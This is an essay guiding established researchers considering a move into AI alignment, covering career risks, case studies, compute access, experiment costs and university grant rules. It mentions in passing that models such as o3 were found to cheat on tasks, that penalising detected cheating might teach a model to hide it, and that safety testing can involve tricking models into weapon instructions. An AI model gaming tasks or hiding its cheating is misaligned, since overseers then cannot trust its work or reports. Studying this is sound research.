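Multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding up the results gives a · b. ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in *a*, and ‖b‖ is the same for *b*. A paper that cites the same journals as before in the same proportions has a distance of 0, and a paper that cites none of them has a distance of 1.

Suppose a statistician has cited two statistics journals ten times each. Their new paper cites one of them and a machine-learning journal ten times each. The lists are (10, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 10), so the fraction is 100/200 and the distance is 0.5.

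Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a "hit" if it was among the 5% most cited. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, were also 35% less likely to be published if they were far from the researchers' earlier work.

The fall from 7.4% to 2.2% comes from comparing papers by different people, and scientists who move a long way may have been less successful to begin with. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared papers by the same person, and found a smaller penalty. This smaller figure is more relevant to outsiders who want to know what a move would do to their own work. Even it may be too large, because some people change subject when their old project has stopped working, and their next few papers might have done badly anyway.

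The penalty appeared at every career stage, so seniority doesn't seem to protect researchers from it. It also remained when researchers worked with new co-authors or had funding. A co-author from alignment might still reduce the penalty, but a professor can't count on a good collaborator and a grant to make up for everything they don't yet know.

An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version raised several doubts in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). One was that the rewards of a move may come later. Another was about the decision to measure distance by journals instead of fields. That decision matters for alignment because much of the theory is in forum posts. Also, a complexity theorist who writes about AI debate and cites mostly complexity theory would seem to have hardly moved, even if the subject was completely new to them.

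### Is the pandemic a fair comparison?

The study's closest parallel to alignment is COVID-19. In 2020, scientists from many disciplines turned to an urgent problem outside their usual work, as alignment researchers now ask outsiders to do. Papers about the pandemic generally had more impact than other papers because so many people wanted the information. But impact fell steeply as scientists moved further from their earlier research, which largely offset the advantage of the topic.

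Newcomers to pandemic research competed with virologists and epidemiologists, who had settled methods. Alignment researchers don't agree on their methods, so they may have less of a head start over a good outsider. Many pandemic papers were also rushed, while a statistician can spend a year learning about alignment before publishing anything. On the other hand, virology had textbooks and experienced reviewers long before alignment did. Nobody has measured the penalty for moving into alignment, and it could be larger or smaller than in the pandemic.

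The study also can't show what happens to people who stay in a new field. A scientist's fifth alignment paper is close to the previous four, so it doesn't count as a long move. Hill and colleagues therefore measured the penalty for entering a new field. An economist who spends ten years on alignment might recover everything lost in the first two, or might never do as well as they would have in economics.

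Citations are also a poor measure of what many of these people want to achieve. A proof that a proposed safeguard can't work might stop a company from relying on it and still look to a promotion committee like a paper with thirty citations. The mismatch may be getting worse, since Hill and colleagues found that the pivot penalty has grown over the decades. *Nature* responded with an editorial arguing that institutions should encourage researchers to explore new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

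For now, outsiders can reduce the risk of changing fields by starting with topics close to their own field. An auction theorist who studies incentives for AI systems can use most of their training, but would have to learn nearly everything anew to study a model's internal workings. The data are consistent with this advice, though they don't prove that choosing a nearer topic would improve any particular person's work.

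### What it takes to move a scientist

A funder might hope to offset the disadvantages of changing fields with money. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how far scientists will move from their usual subject for a given amount of money, using data from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The agency sometimes offers grants for a particular topic, and Myers looked at which scientists responded.

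Myers concluded that scientists need a substantial amount of funding to move even to topics only marginally different from their own. These were biomedical scientists moving within biomedicine, and a move from genetics to AI alignment would be a much larger change. But a biology laboratory may depend on equipment, cell lines and trained staff that are of little use for another topic. A mathematician has less to replace, so the finding may be a poor guide to how much funding a mathematician would need.

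The study also describes scientists in general, but some people already want to work on alignment and need only enough money to make it possible. A funder who can find them may get more for its money than Myers's estimates suggest. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than make up for the extra cost of paying them to change direction.

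### Which moves can be undone?

Researchers can return to their old field most easily if they take on an alignment project without leaving their post. Bergemann and Morris, the economists working on incentives for AI systems, can return to other questions in economics when their grant ends. They lose the papers they would otherwise have written, but they keep their positions. A professor who wants more time for alignment could reduce their university contract to three days a week and spend the other two at a non-profit. This keeps the research group going if the university agrees and each job stays within its allotted days.

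A sabbatical is also easy to reverse. The university usually pays some or all of the professor's salary for a semester or a year, and often requires the professor to return. The drawback is that sabbaticals are short. Someone who needs four months to learn the background has little of a semester left for research, and may have to wait years for the next sabbatical.

Unpaid leave can last longer and allows the researcher to take a job at a company. The university holds the post but may refuse to extend the leave. In a secondment, the researcher remains a university employee while working for another organisation, which often reimburses the university for the salary. This could suit a government institute that needs an economist for eighteen months, but both institutions have to agree on who owns the work.

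Resignation is much harder to undo. Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics and later helped found Resolution, has no such post to return to. A former professor who wants to return normally has to apply for an advertised job and compete with people who stayed in the discipline. A very eminent scientist might be invited back, but most established researchers can't count on that.

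Changing fields can disrupt a researcher's funding, supervision and contact with colleagues even if their post is safe. Grants run for a fixed term, and reviewers of the next application will want to see recent results. Doctoral students can't pause for a year while their supervisor studies AI alignment, so they need regular calls or another supervisor. Researchers also lose touch with new results in their original field, conference gossip and colleagues' unpublished ideas.

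Returning to a field is harder in some disciplines than others, partly because knowledge goes out of date at different rates. A geometer can come back after two years and find the old theorems still true, though someone else may have solved the problem they planned to work on. A neuroscientist who closed a laboratory has to hire and train people again. AI may also make long absences do more damage to a career. *Risky Business*, from the physics foundation FQxI, describes a study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers, in which researchers who used AI published more than three times as many articles as those who didn't. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since prolific researchers may be keener to use it. But if it did, colleagues who stayed in the field could get far ahead in a year.

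Published papers, a sense of which problems are worth trying, and technical skill last much longer, as do friendships with former colleagues. Those friendships may matter most when someone wants to return to their old field.

A short trial puts very little at risk. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* describes a six-week programme in mathematical approaches to alignment, for researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields. Participants could attend in London or work remotely, and the aim was to develop a research proposal. Most people could not finish a serious paper in six weeks, but a physicist could find out whether the subject interests them.

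### Scott Aaronson's two years at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is the best-documented case of someone who left his field and came back. In June 2022 he announced in a blog post, *OpenAI!*, that he was taking a year's leave to study the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take for him to work on alignment. He had replied that money was not the main thing and that he would need a technical question he might be able to answer from an unusual angle. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask if Aaronson was serious.

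Aaronson gave up less than most people would in such a move. He worked mainly from home in Texas and kept 30% of his time for his students, his postdocs and the quantum computing centre he ran. He also stayed close to his own subject. When a commenter suggested that he was too old to contribute to AI, Aaronson, then 41, replied that he would be doing complexity theory, as he had throughout his career. He had begun his doctorate in AI before switching to quantum computing. But he had to drop a popular course on quantum information, and wrote that the students who had been counting on it made him hesitate more than anything else.

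Aaronson's year of leave became two, according to World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson*. He was still on leave in January 2024, when he spoke to The Texas Orator (2024), a student publication. Leave can easily grow like this, because a newcomer may spend most of the first year learning enough to be useful.

Aaronson returned to his post in Austin and added alignment to his original research on quantum computing. In 2025, he announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that he had received a large grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to build a group of students and postdocs working on theory for alignment. He already had two doctoral students in the area, and he was also applying for grants to continue his quantum computing work.

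During his leave at OpenAI, Aaronson developed a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would help people recognise text written by AI. According to Aaronson, OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers, although Google DeepMind later deployed something very similar. Outsiders who join a company for a year may find that it doesn't use their best work, and they have little time to persuade it to.

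Aaronson is also far from typical. He held a named chair and had a widely read blog, and a frontier lab invited him personally. Paul Christiano, one of his former undergraduates, had already brought ideas from complexity theory into alignment, and he helped Aaronson get started. A chemist without these advantages could still ask for the same arrangement, especially the 30% of time for existing students, but might not get it.

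### Jacob Tsimerman's move

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, made a more dramatic change. In July 2026 he won a Fields Medal for work that includes a joint proof of the André–Oort conjecture, which had been open since the 1990s. At a press conference afterwards he announced that he would go to OpenAI to work on AI safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he was leaving the university, but he apparently kept his post, since Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he took leave. The notes to his interview on the podcast TOE also describe the departure as temporary and say he was grieving as he left.

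The timing made the move much less risky. Only mathematicians under 40 can win the medal, and Tsimerman was 38 in his last year of eligibility. He told Quanta Magazine that for two years he had put aside fun side projects for work he thought would impress the judges (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026). He had the prize by the time he left, and he will keep it even if his alignment papers turn out badly. A mathematician of the same age who still hoped for a major prize or a promotion would be giving up far more.

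Tsimerman also has an unusual record of moving successfully. He told Quanta that he likes to learn the tools of one area and take them to another where nobody is using them yet. In 2018, for example, he and two colleagues proved Griffiths' conjecture, a problem in geometry, partly with tools he had learned from his work on André–Oort. The pivot penalty is an average, so his career doesn't contradict it. He also stayed within mathematics, and one of his co-authors already specialised in geometry. Moving into AI safety is a bigger change, and it is far too early to say how it will go.

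In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and serves as scientific director. With an initial US$10 million from Coefficient Giving, it plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who develop the most advanced models. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the first full semester begins in January 2027, and that the institute will hold seminars and form working groups, much like a mathematics department.

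This design seems sensible for professors who don't want to resign. A semester fits the academic calendar, and the participants will all be new to alignment, which may be less awkward than joining a team of younger researchers who know more. But to save time, the institute will bypass peer review when necessary and publish through blogs or lecture notes. Tsimerman told Be Giant that the institute isn't interested in credit at all. A tenured professor can do without credit, but an associate professor may need at least one ordinary paper from the semester. Nobody has returned from the programme yet, so we don't know how many participants will continue with alignment once they are teaching again.

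### The risk of staying put

These comparisons depend on the home field staying much the same for researchers who remain in it. Some mathematicians now doubt that theirs will. Tsimerman told Quanta that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries about preparing them for a career that may not exist.

He also worries that AI could take away the reason many people do mathematics. In May 2026 he wrote on X that many mainly enjoy solving problems, and might not want to do mathematics any more if that disappeared. His view is the most drastic that Quanta Magazine describes. Some mathematicians still doubt that AI is useful for serious research, and others, including Terence Tao, imagine it as a powerful assistant.

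If Tsimerman is right, established researchers are still better protected than beginners. A postdoc who can't find a job has to leave the field, while a tenured professor can keep drawing a salary and proving theorems, even if an AI could prove them faster. But professors depend on younger people for much of their research and a good part of their enjoyment of it. If fewer students want to start a doctorate in number theory, a number theorist loses less by leaving.

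Ken Ono held an endowed chair in mathematics at the University of Virginia when he took leave to become the founding mathematician at Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI tools for checking proofs. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he recalls asking himself whether writing 20 more papers for specialists would serve science better than taking part in the development of AI. Axiom's work is not alignment research, although similar tools might one day check computer code written by AI. Mathematicians who are ready to leave their subject may therefore have attractive options outside alignment.

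Funding is another reason for researchers to consider leaving their field, at least in the United States. When Aaronson announced his alignment grant in 2025, he didn't know whether he would get any of the grants he had applied for in quantum computing. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, had just halved the number of graduate fellowships it awarded. A theorist in that position might turn to alignment because grants there can pay for students, without being especially worried about AI. The work could still be good, but people who come for the funding may leave when funding in their original field recovers.

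AI may take over many of the proofs in alignment too, so a mathematician who moves there only to escape competition from AI may face it again within a few years. Someone who moves because they want the problem solved has less reason to mind.

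## What research is possible without a frontier lab's computers and models?

Many alignment questions can be studied without a frontier lab's computing budget, which no university can match. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI.

Some research questions require computing power, mostly GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Others require only an interface for sending text to a company's model and reading its replies. Still others require access to the model's internals (its parameters and the calculations it makes with them) or to records of how the company trained it.

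| Example question | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Which claims can a weak judge check? | Pen and paper |
| What mistakes do people make when they judge AI debates? | Participants and some saved debates |
| How often do models cheat after an instruction not to? | An interface to several models |
| What happens inside a model just before it cheats? | An open-weight model and a few GPUs |
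| Does punishing detected cheating teach a small model to hide it? | An open-weight model and enough GPUs to retrain it |
| When in its training did the newest model learn to cheat? | The company's own training records |

Complexity theorists, philosophers and many psychologists can therefore start with the resources they already have. Researchers can study a model's behaviour through an interface, but they can't do most interpretability research that way because the interface returns text without showing the calculations behind it.

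The last question in the table may be impossible to answer outside the company. Even developers who release a model's parameters often withhold the training data, the rewards and the model's earlier versions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Pythia, a family of small models, is a partial substitute because its developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. Researchers can study how a behavior develops in Pythia, but they would still have to show that it develops the same way in a much larger model.

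### How much computing do universities have?

The usual figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, about 60% of them PhD students, in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey is small and old, but there seems to be no newer equivalent. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it in November 2026.

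Published papers give a similar picture. Hao, Huang and colleagues studied papers on large general-purpose models at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024 (*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, 2025). The median was four GPUs, and only studies of pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, used significantly more. The true median may be higher, because only about a sixth of the papers gave a number, and when the team asked authors about 140 of those, 46% had used more GPUs than they reported and 15% had used fewer. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that among language-processing papers from 2025 that gave a number, 35.9% used one or two GPUs and 11.7% used nine or more.

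Four GPUs are enough to study a small model's internals or to retrain it for a particular purpose. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four good ones could train a one-billion-parameter Pythia model from scratch in 18 days. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Transformer.

These numbers are for people who already work on AI. A chemist or economist may have a university cluster they have never used, or no cluster at all. The University of Utah bought 80 high-end GPUs for $2.15 million, and anyone with an account at its computing centre can use them. One professor at an American liberal-arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs.

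### Can open-weight models replace the newest ones?

Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through a company's interface. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

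Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

All these estimates compare released models. Labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the estimates understate how far behind outsiders are, and nobody outside the labs knows by how much. The delay matters little for some findings, such as METR's discovery that o3 cheated, which remained useful because later models cheated too. The delay matters much more for a danger that appears only above some level of ability, because outsiders might not be able to study it until a company had used the model internally for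 months.

Models with equal scores can also behave differently. If two companies train equally capable models with different rewards, one model may cheat far more than the other. A psychologist who finds a habit in Kimi has good reason to look for it in Claude, but can't assume it is there.

A model that anyone can download may still be too big to run. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, more than three times what the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use. Researchers can instead use a shared service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, led from Northeastern University. It runs large open-weight models on its own computers, and researchers send it code that reads or changes the models' internal calculations. They can also use a smaller model. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open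 models that could run on a single consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier.

### A budget for one experiment

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether the wording of an instruction affects how often models cheat on short coding problems. Testing 200 problems with four wordings, five times each, takes 4,000 runs per model. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. If each run uses 2,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, each model reads 8 million tokens and writes 20 million in total. The prices below are from October 2026, as reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

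| Item | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $216 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $216 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $432 |
| Pilot runs, a quarter as many again | | $216 |
| Two assistants who each check 600 answers, at five minutes an answer and $25 an hour | | $2,500 |
| Total | | $3,580 |

The assistants cost more than twice as much as the models. Many psychology departments could pay for this without a grant.

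Longer tasks would cost more. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts Kimi's average cost at $2.11 per task on the company's main index, which includes demanding office and programming work. At that price, 4,000 runs would cost $8,440 for Kimi alone. The psychologist could cut the experiment to 50 problems and two wordings, which would cost $1,055, but might then see too little cheating to compare the wordings. METR found a cheating rate of 0.7% across one large set of tasks. At that rate, 500 runs would produce three or four cases, and 4,000 runs would produce about 28, or seven per wording, so the psychologist would need problems on which models cheat more often.

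Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI falls 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later another could do so for $0.0004. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year.

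At Roodman and Bye's rate, the cost of the main runs would fall from $864 to about $66 in a year for models of the same ability. This helps researchers who need many runs of a good-enough model, for example to test a new way of detecting cheating. Those who always want the newest models will save much less.

### Programmes that offer access

American researchers can apply for free time on public computers. The ACCESS programme, funded by the National Science Foundation, approves small requests quickly, which suits a first project. Its current funding award ends in 2027. A newer programme for AI, the NAIRR Pilot, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the pilot's permanent successor. Allen and Taufer note that about 71% of users of the national computers from 2014 to 2023 were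 at the most research-intensive universities. The European Union has a similar programme, EuroHPC, and the UK's Alignment Project offers computing along with its grants.

AI companies mostly offer researchers credits for using their models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000, which last 12 months and cover only publicly available models. The full amount would pay for the psychologist's runs on GPT-6.1 Sol several times over, but not for those on Kimi or Claude. OpenAI says it especially wants to support researchers with limited resources. Anthropic gives free credits for safety and alignment research, but these don't cover unreleased models either. In an earlier application form, included in *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, Anthropic asked for links to the applicant's most relevant alignment research, which most established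 outsiders don't have.

OpenAI also plans to give 100,000 academics a year of free ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that this access would be roughly equivalent to the $200-a-month subscription, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says grants approved after 16 November come with the cheaper Plus version. A subscription can help a mathematician write code or check a proof, but it is less suitable for experiments, which need thousands of runs under fixed conditions.

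Researchers who win access can't always use it. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, received a 25-seat workspace from an AI company for a scientific team. University policy required a review of even free AI tools, so Lavinda asked whether the team could use the workspace with public data. Eighteen days later the only response was an automatic ticket, and the university still hadn't replied when *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) described the case. One case can't show how common such delays are. Lavinda also examined the public terms of ten access programmes and found that six didn't say how long access would last.

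The type of support may also affect what people study. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cited AI models. Papers supported by credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, while papers supported by public computing time or donated hardware were more likely to use them and to modify a model. But researchers may apply for whatever support suits a project they have already chosen. Still, an outsider who wants to study a model's internals should probably ask for GPUs, since credits for a closed model won't help.

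### Are outsiders allowed to test the models?

AI companies commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safety measures. An experiment on how people judge a model's answers is unlikely to break this rule, but a study of ways to trick a model into explaining how to make a weapon might. The company could then suspend the researcher's account partway through the study, or in principle take legal action.

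Computer security has dealt with a similar conflict for decades. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw, and some companies pay for these reports. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, recommend that AI developers learn from this experience. They note that people are developing disclosure practices for AI, but that unclear and inconsistent policies still put researchers at risk.

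In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which AI companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing. A criminal can also claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could help decide whom to trust. This would favour professors over people working alone.

Researchers can avoid account suspensions by testing an open-weight model on their own computers, though its licence may still set conditions. Early access to a company's unreleased models is more restricted. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed safety researchers to test forthcoming models such as o3-mini, but only for safety research. The researchers could not share their access, and OpenAI could read their prompts and end their access.

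### Do people need to join a company?

David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, and that work without such access can seem less relevant. Transformer reports that this belief persists even though access varies within companies. A researcher who leaves a university for better access might therefore not get it, and would also have to let the company review what they publish.

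The belief that all serious work happens inside the companies may keep more people out than the shortage of computers and models itself does. Nobody has measured either effect, and Krueger was describing AI researchers, who can ask friends at the companies what access they really have. A physicist or economist is less likely to have such friends, and so may be more likely to hold this belief. A researcher with a question about model behaviour could test it better by spending a few hundred dollars on pilot runs with public models than by applying for a job.

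## Can a university accept and use the grants on offer?

A department can often find a few thousand dollars for a professor to run experiments on AI models. A professor who wants to hire a student or teach less usually needs a grant, and the university has to agree to its terms. AI safety donors tend to fund short projects and limit what they pay towards the university's own costs, but universities have students to support for years and buildings to maintain.

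### How a university pays for research

A university normally pays a tenured professor's salary from its own budget, through a permanent post called a salary line. The salary covers both teaching and research. A professor who wants a term free of teaching can sometimes use a grant to pay for a replacement, an arrangement called a buy-out. Doctoral students need funding for four to six years, usually from a mix of fellowships, teaching jobs and their supervisor's grants.

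A university's indirect costs, or overheads, cover things its research projects share, such as buildings, equipment, electricity and the staff who make sure research follows federal rules. American universities negotiate a rate with the federal government every two to four years, and federal grants add that percentage to a project's direct costs, such as salaries and supplies. The money goes to the institution rather than the investigator, and Good Science Project's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs* notes that some researchers see overheads as an unfair tax on grants they have won.

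### A grant with $51,000 missing

Dan Gross, an economist who studies research funding, explains in Statecraft's interview *How to Save Science Funding* that his university, Duke, has a 61% overhead rate. If he asks the National Science Foundation (NSF) for $100,000 in direct costs, he has to budget another $61,000 for overheads.

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overheads to 10% of direct costs. The same project could therefore bring in at most $110,000, and Duke would receive $51,000 less for overheads than from a federal grant. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that also funds AI safety, instead allows 10% of the whole award, which would give Duke about $11,100 for overheads.

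The real gap is probably smaller than $51,000. Gross and his colleagues studied around 350 research institutions and found that many had negotiated rates of 50–70% but usually received 30–50%, because federal rules exclude some grants and some spending. The average rate received was about 40%, which would reduce the gap to $30,000. Their data came from medical research grants, but they think the pattern probably holds for the NSF too.

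A small theoretical project also adds little to what a university spends, since the professor's office and the library are already there. But if every funder paid only the extra cost of its own project, nobody would pay for the buildings. Even federal rates may be too low. The University of California maintains that the full negotiated rate doesn't cover the cost of research. Pierre Azoulay, the other economist in the Statecraft interview, says nobody really knows, and points out that administrators have an incentive to claim a shortfall.

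### What the grants office may do

The university can refuse a grant with such low overheads. Azoulay says that professors at MIT, his own university, need special authorisation from the provost to accept one, and don't always get it. If the provost agrees, a fund may make up the difference. According to Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences pays for overheads that an outside funder doesn't cover, which means diverting money from other priorities. The faculty also charges overheads on gifts, so calling a grant a gift wouldn't avoid them.

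A professor may also have to persuade people who gain nothing from the grant. Valparaiso University's *Grant Indirect Costs Policy* (2023) treats a reduced rate as exceptional and requires convincing evidence. If the university accepts a reduced rate, the investigator, department chair and dean lose their usual share of the overhead money. A dean choosing between two similar proposals would therefore have a reason to prefer the one with a federal grant.

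Some universities accept a lower rate if the funder publishes it and applies it to everyone, so a professor should send the grants office Coefficient Giving's policy before writing a proposal. The university may also be able to count some overheads as direct costs. Suppose Duke can identify $15,000 of computing and administration that only this project will use. The project's direct costs rise to $115,000 and Coefficient Giving's limit on overheads to $11,500. Duke then receives $26,500 towards costs it would otherwise have paid from overheads, and the gap falls from $51,000 to $34,500.

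Small grants can also fail to interest administrators. In *my experience getting funding for my biological research*, a LessWrong post, a biologist describes several hours of meetings about a private grant. One administrator said the grant wasn't worth their time because they wanted people who would bring in at least $20 million. This is one person's account, and nobody seems to have counted how often universities refuse or delay such grants. A large endowment makes it easier to accept them, and NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* notes that smaller institutions have fewer ways to cover unpaid overheads.

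Donors have a good reason to limit overhead. At a 10% rate, $1 million pays for about $909,000 of direct costs, compared with $621,000 at 61%, so the donor gets 46% more research for the same money. Azoulay thinks the government should welcome this, because donors make use of laboratories that it has already helped to pay for. Foundations pay for about 6% of American university research and the federal government for 55%, so universities can subsidise a few grants with low overhead rates. They couldn't do the same if most of their grants paid 10%.

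### What funders offer

AI safety funders can decide quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a now-closed call for technical safety research, initially asked for only 300 words. The funder expected to reply within two weeks and to decide about two months after receiving a full proposal, whereas the NSF usually takes around six months.

Schmidt Sciences invited proposals in 2026 for the Science of Trustworthy AI programme. It also joined Google DeepMind and others in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research on groups of AI agents that work for different people or companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* sets out the terms of its international fund for alignment research. The institute's *Grants* describes its Challenge Fund, which offers smaller grants. Canada's contribution to the Alignment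 Project includes awards to two researchers at the AI institute Amii (2026).

| Funder and programme | Amount per project | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety call | $50,000–$5 million | Typically 6 months to 2 years for a single project |
| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million–$5 million and above | 1–3 years; overheads of at most 10% |
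| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | Up to $1 million | 1–2 years; the 10% limit applies if Schmidt Sciences pays |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Typically £50,000–£1 million | Access to computing as well as money |
| Amii, Canadian Alignment Project awards | $165,000 | 1 year, with an option on a second; computing included |
| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | Monthly payment after the work, against milestones |

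AI companies pay for some outside research too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million from a company-backed fund. The recipients include the California Institute of Technology and non-profits such as Apollo Research.

The amounts are large enough for most theorists and many experimenters, but the topics may not suit them. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving listed 21 research areas, mostly experiments on language models, and warned that it would set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk, so a philosopher would have had a harder time getting a grant than an interpretability researcher. The list partly reflected the reviewers' expertise, and Coefficient Giving welcomed applicants new to the subject. The joint call on AI agents better suits an economist who studies co-operation or conflict.

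For its larger grants, Schmidt Sciences prioritizes projects that are clearly a main focus for the lead investigator. This is a reasonable way to avoid paying busy professors who would contribute little beyond their names, but it disadvantages people who want to keep most of their research in their home field.

Other funders pay individuals directly. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide to the main donors, reports that one platform, Manifund, can make grants within days. The Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, although it is reorganising and payments may be late. In 2021 it gave $60,000 for a year of independent research to someone moving from theoretical computer science to alignment (EA Funds, *May 2021*, 2021). Such a grant suits a researcher between jobs. Professors usually can't use one to hire a student privately, because universities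 normally insist on handling money for work done by their staff and students.

Outsiders with excellent ideas may also not know anyone who can nominate them for a grant. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support academics and independent researchers. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it has been able to consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record.

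### A two-year grant and a five-year doctorate

A short grant causes the most trouble when a professor wants to take on a new doctoral student. Suppose the grant begins in February, the student arrives in September, and the doctorate takes five years. If the student's stipend, tuition and insurance cost $60,000 a year, the professor needs $300,000.

| Length of grant | Months of the doctorate it covers | Amount it pays | Amount still to find |
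|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | $25,000 | $275,000 |
| 2 years | 17 | $85,000 | $215,000 |
| 3 years | 29 | $145,000 | $155,000 |

The Canadian awards show that a grant's length may be a bigger problem than its amount. Each award is $165,000, which could support a student for two years or more, but the initial term is only one year. An extension without extra money would let the professor spend what was left, but under the joint call such requests are only considered case by case.

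A three-year award may guarantee only the first year of funding. Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects as a series of one-year gifts, and later payments depend partly on progress. Some universities can't advertise a postdoctoral job until they have several years of funding, so Schmidt will consider paying more at the start if the university can show it has such a rule.

Short grants work better for people who are already partway through their training or need only a short contract. A two-year grant can pay a postdoc's whole salary or support a fourth-year student until graduation. The University of Waterloo received $412,500 over two years from Coefficient Giving for a project led by two professors, with doctoral students and a postdoc on the team (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). But these professors already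 worked on AI. A number theorist's fourth-year students have been writing theses on number theory, and it would be unfair to ask them to change subject because their supervisor found a new grant.

Funders like short grants because they can stop paying for projects that don't work. AI also changes so quickly that a five-year plan to test a particular kind of model could be obsolete after a year. The case for short grants is weaker for theoretical work, where a good project may produce nothing publishable for eighteen months and then produce a theorem that stays useful.

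Funders also change their minds about whole subjects. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and reasoning tools closed in early February 2026. Less than three weeks later, the funder announced it was winding down its forecasting fund and expected to support fewer of the projects than planned. The field lost funding much more suddenly when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. A professor who has promised a student five years of support needs another source of money in case funding disappears again.

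### Are government grants still the safer choice?

The NSF funds most areas of science outside medicine, and its grants often last about three years. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees Britain's research councils and helps fund the Alignment Project, has long paid 80% of the full cost of a typical research project, including overheads. British universities are therefore used to covering the rest, but a grant that limits overheads to 10% can leave them with more to cover than a UKRI grant does.

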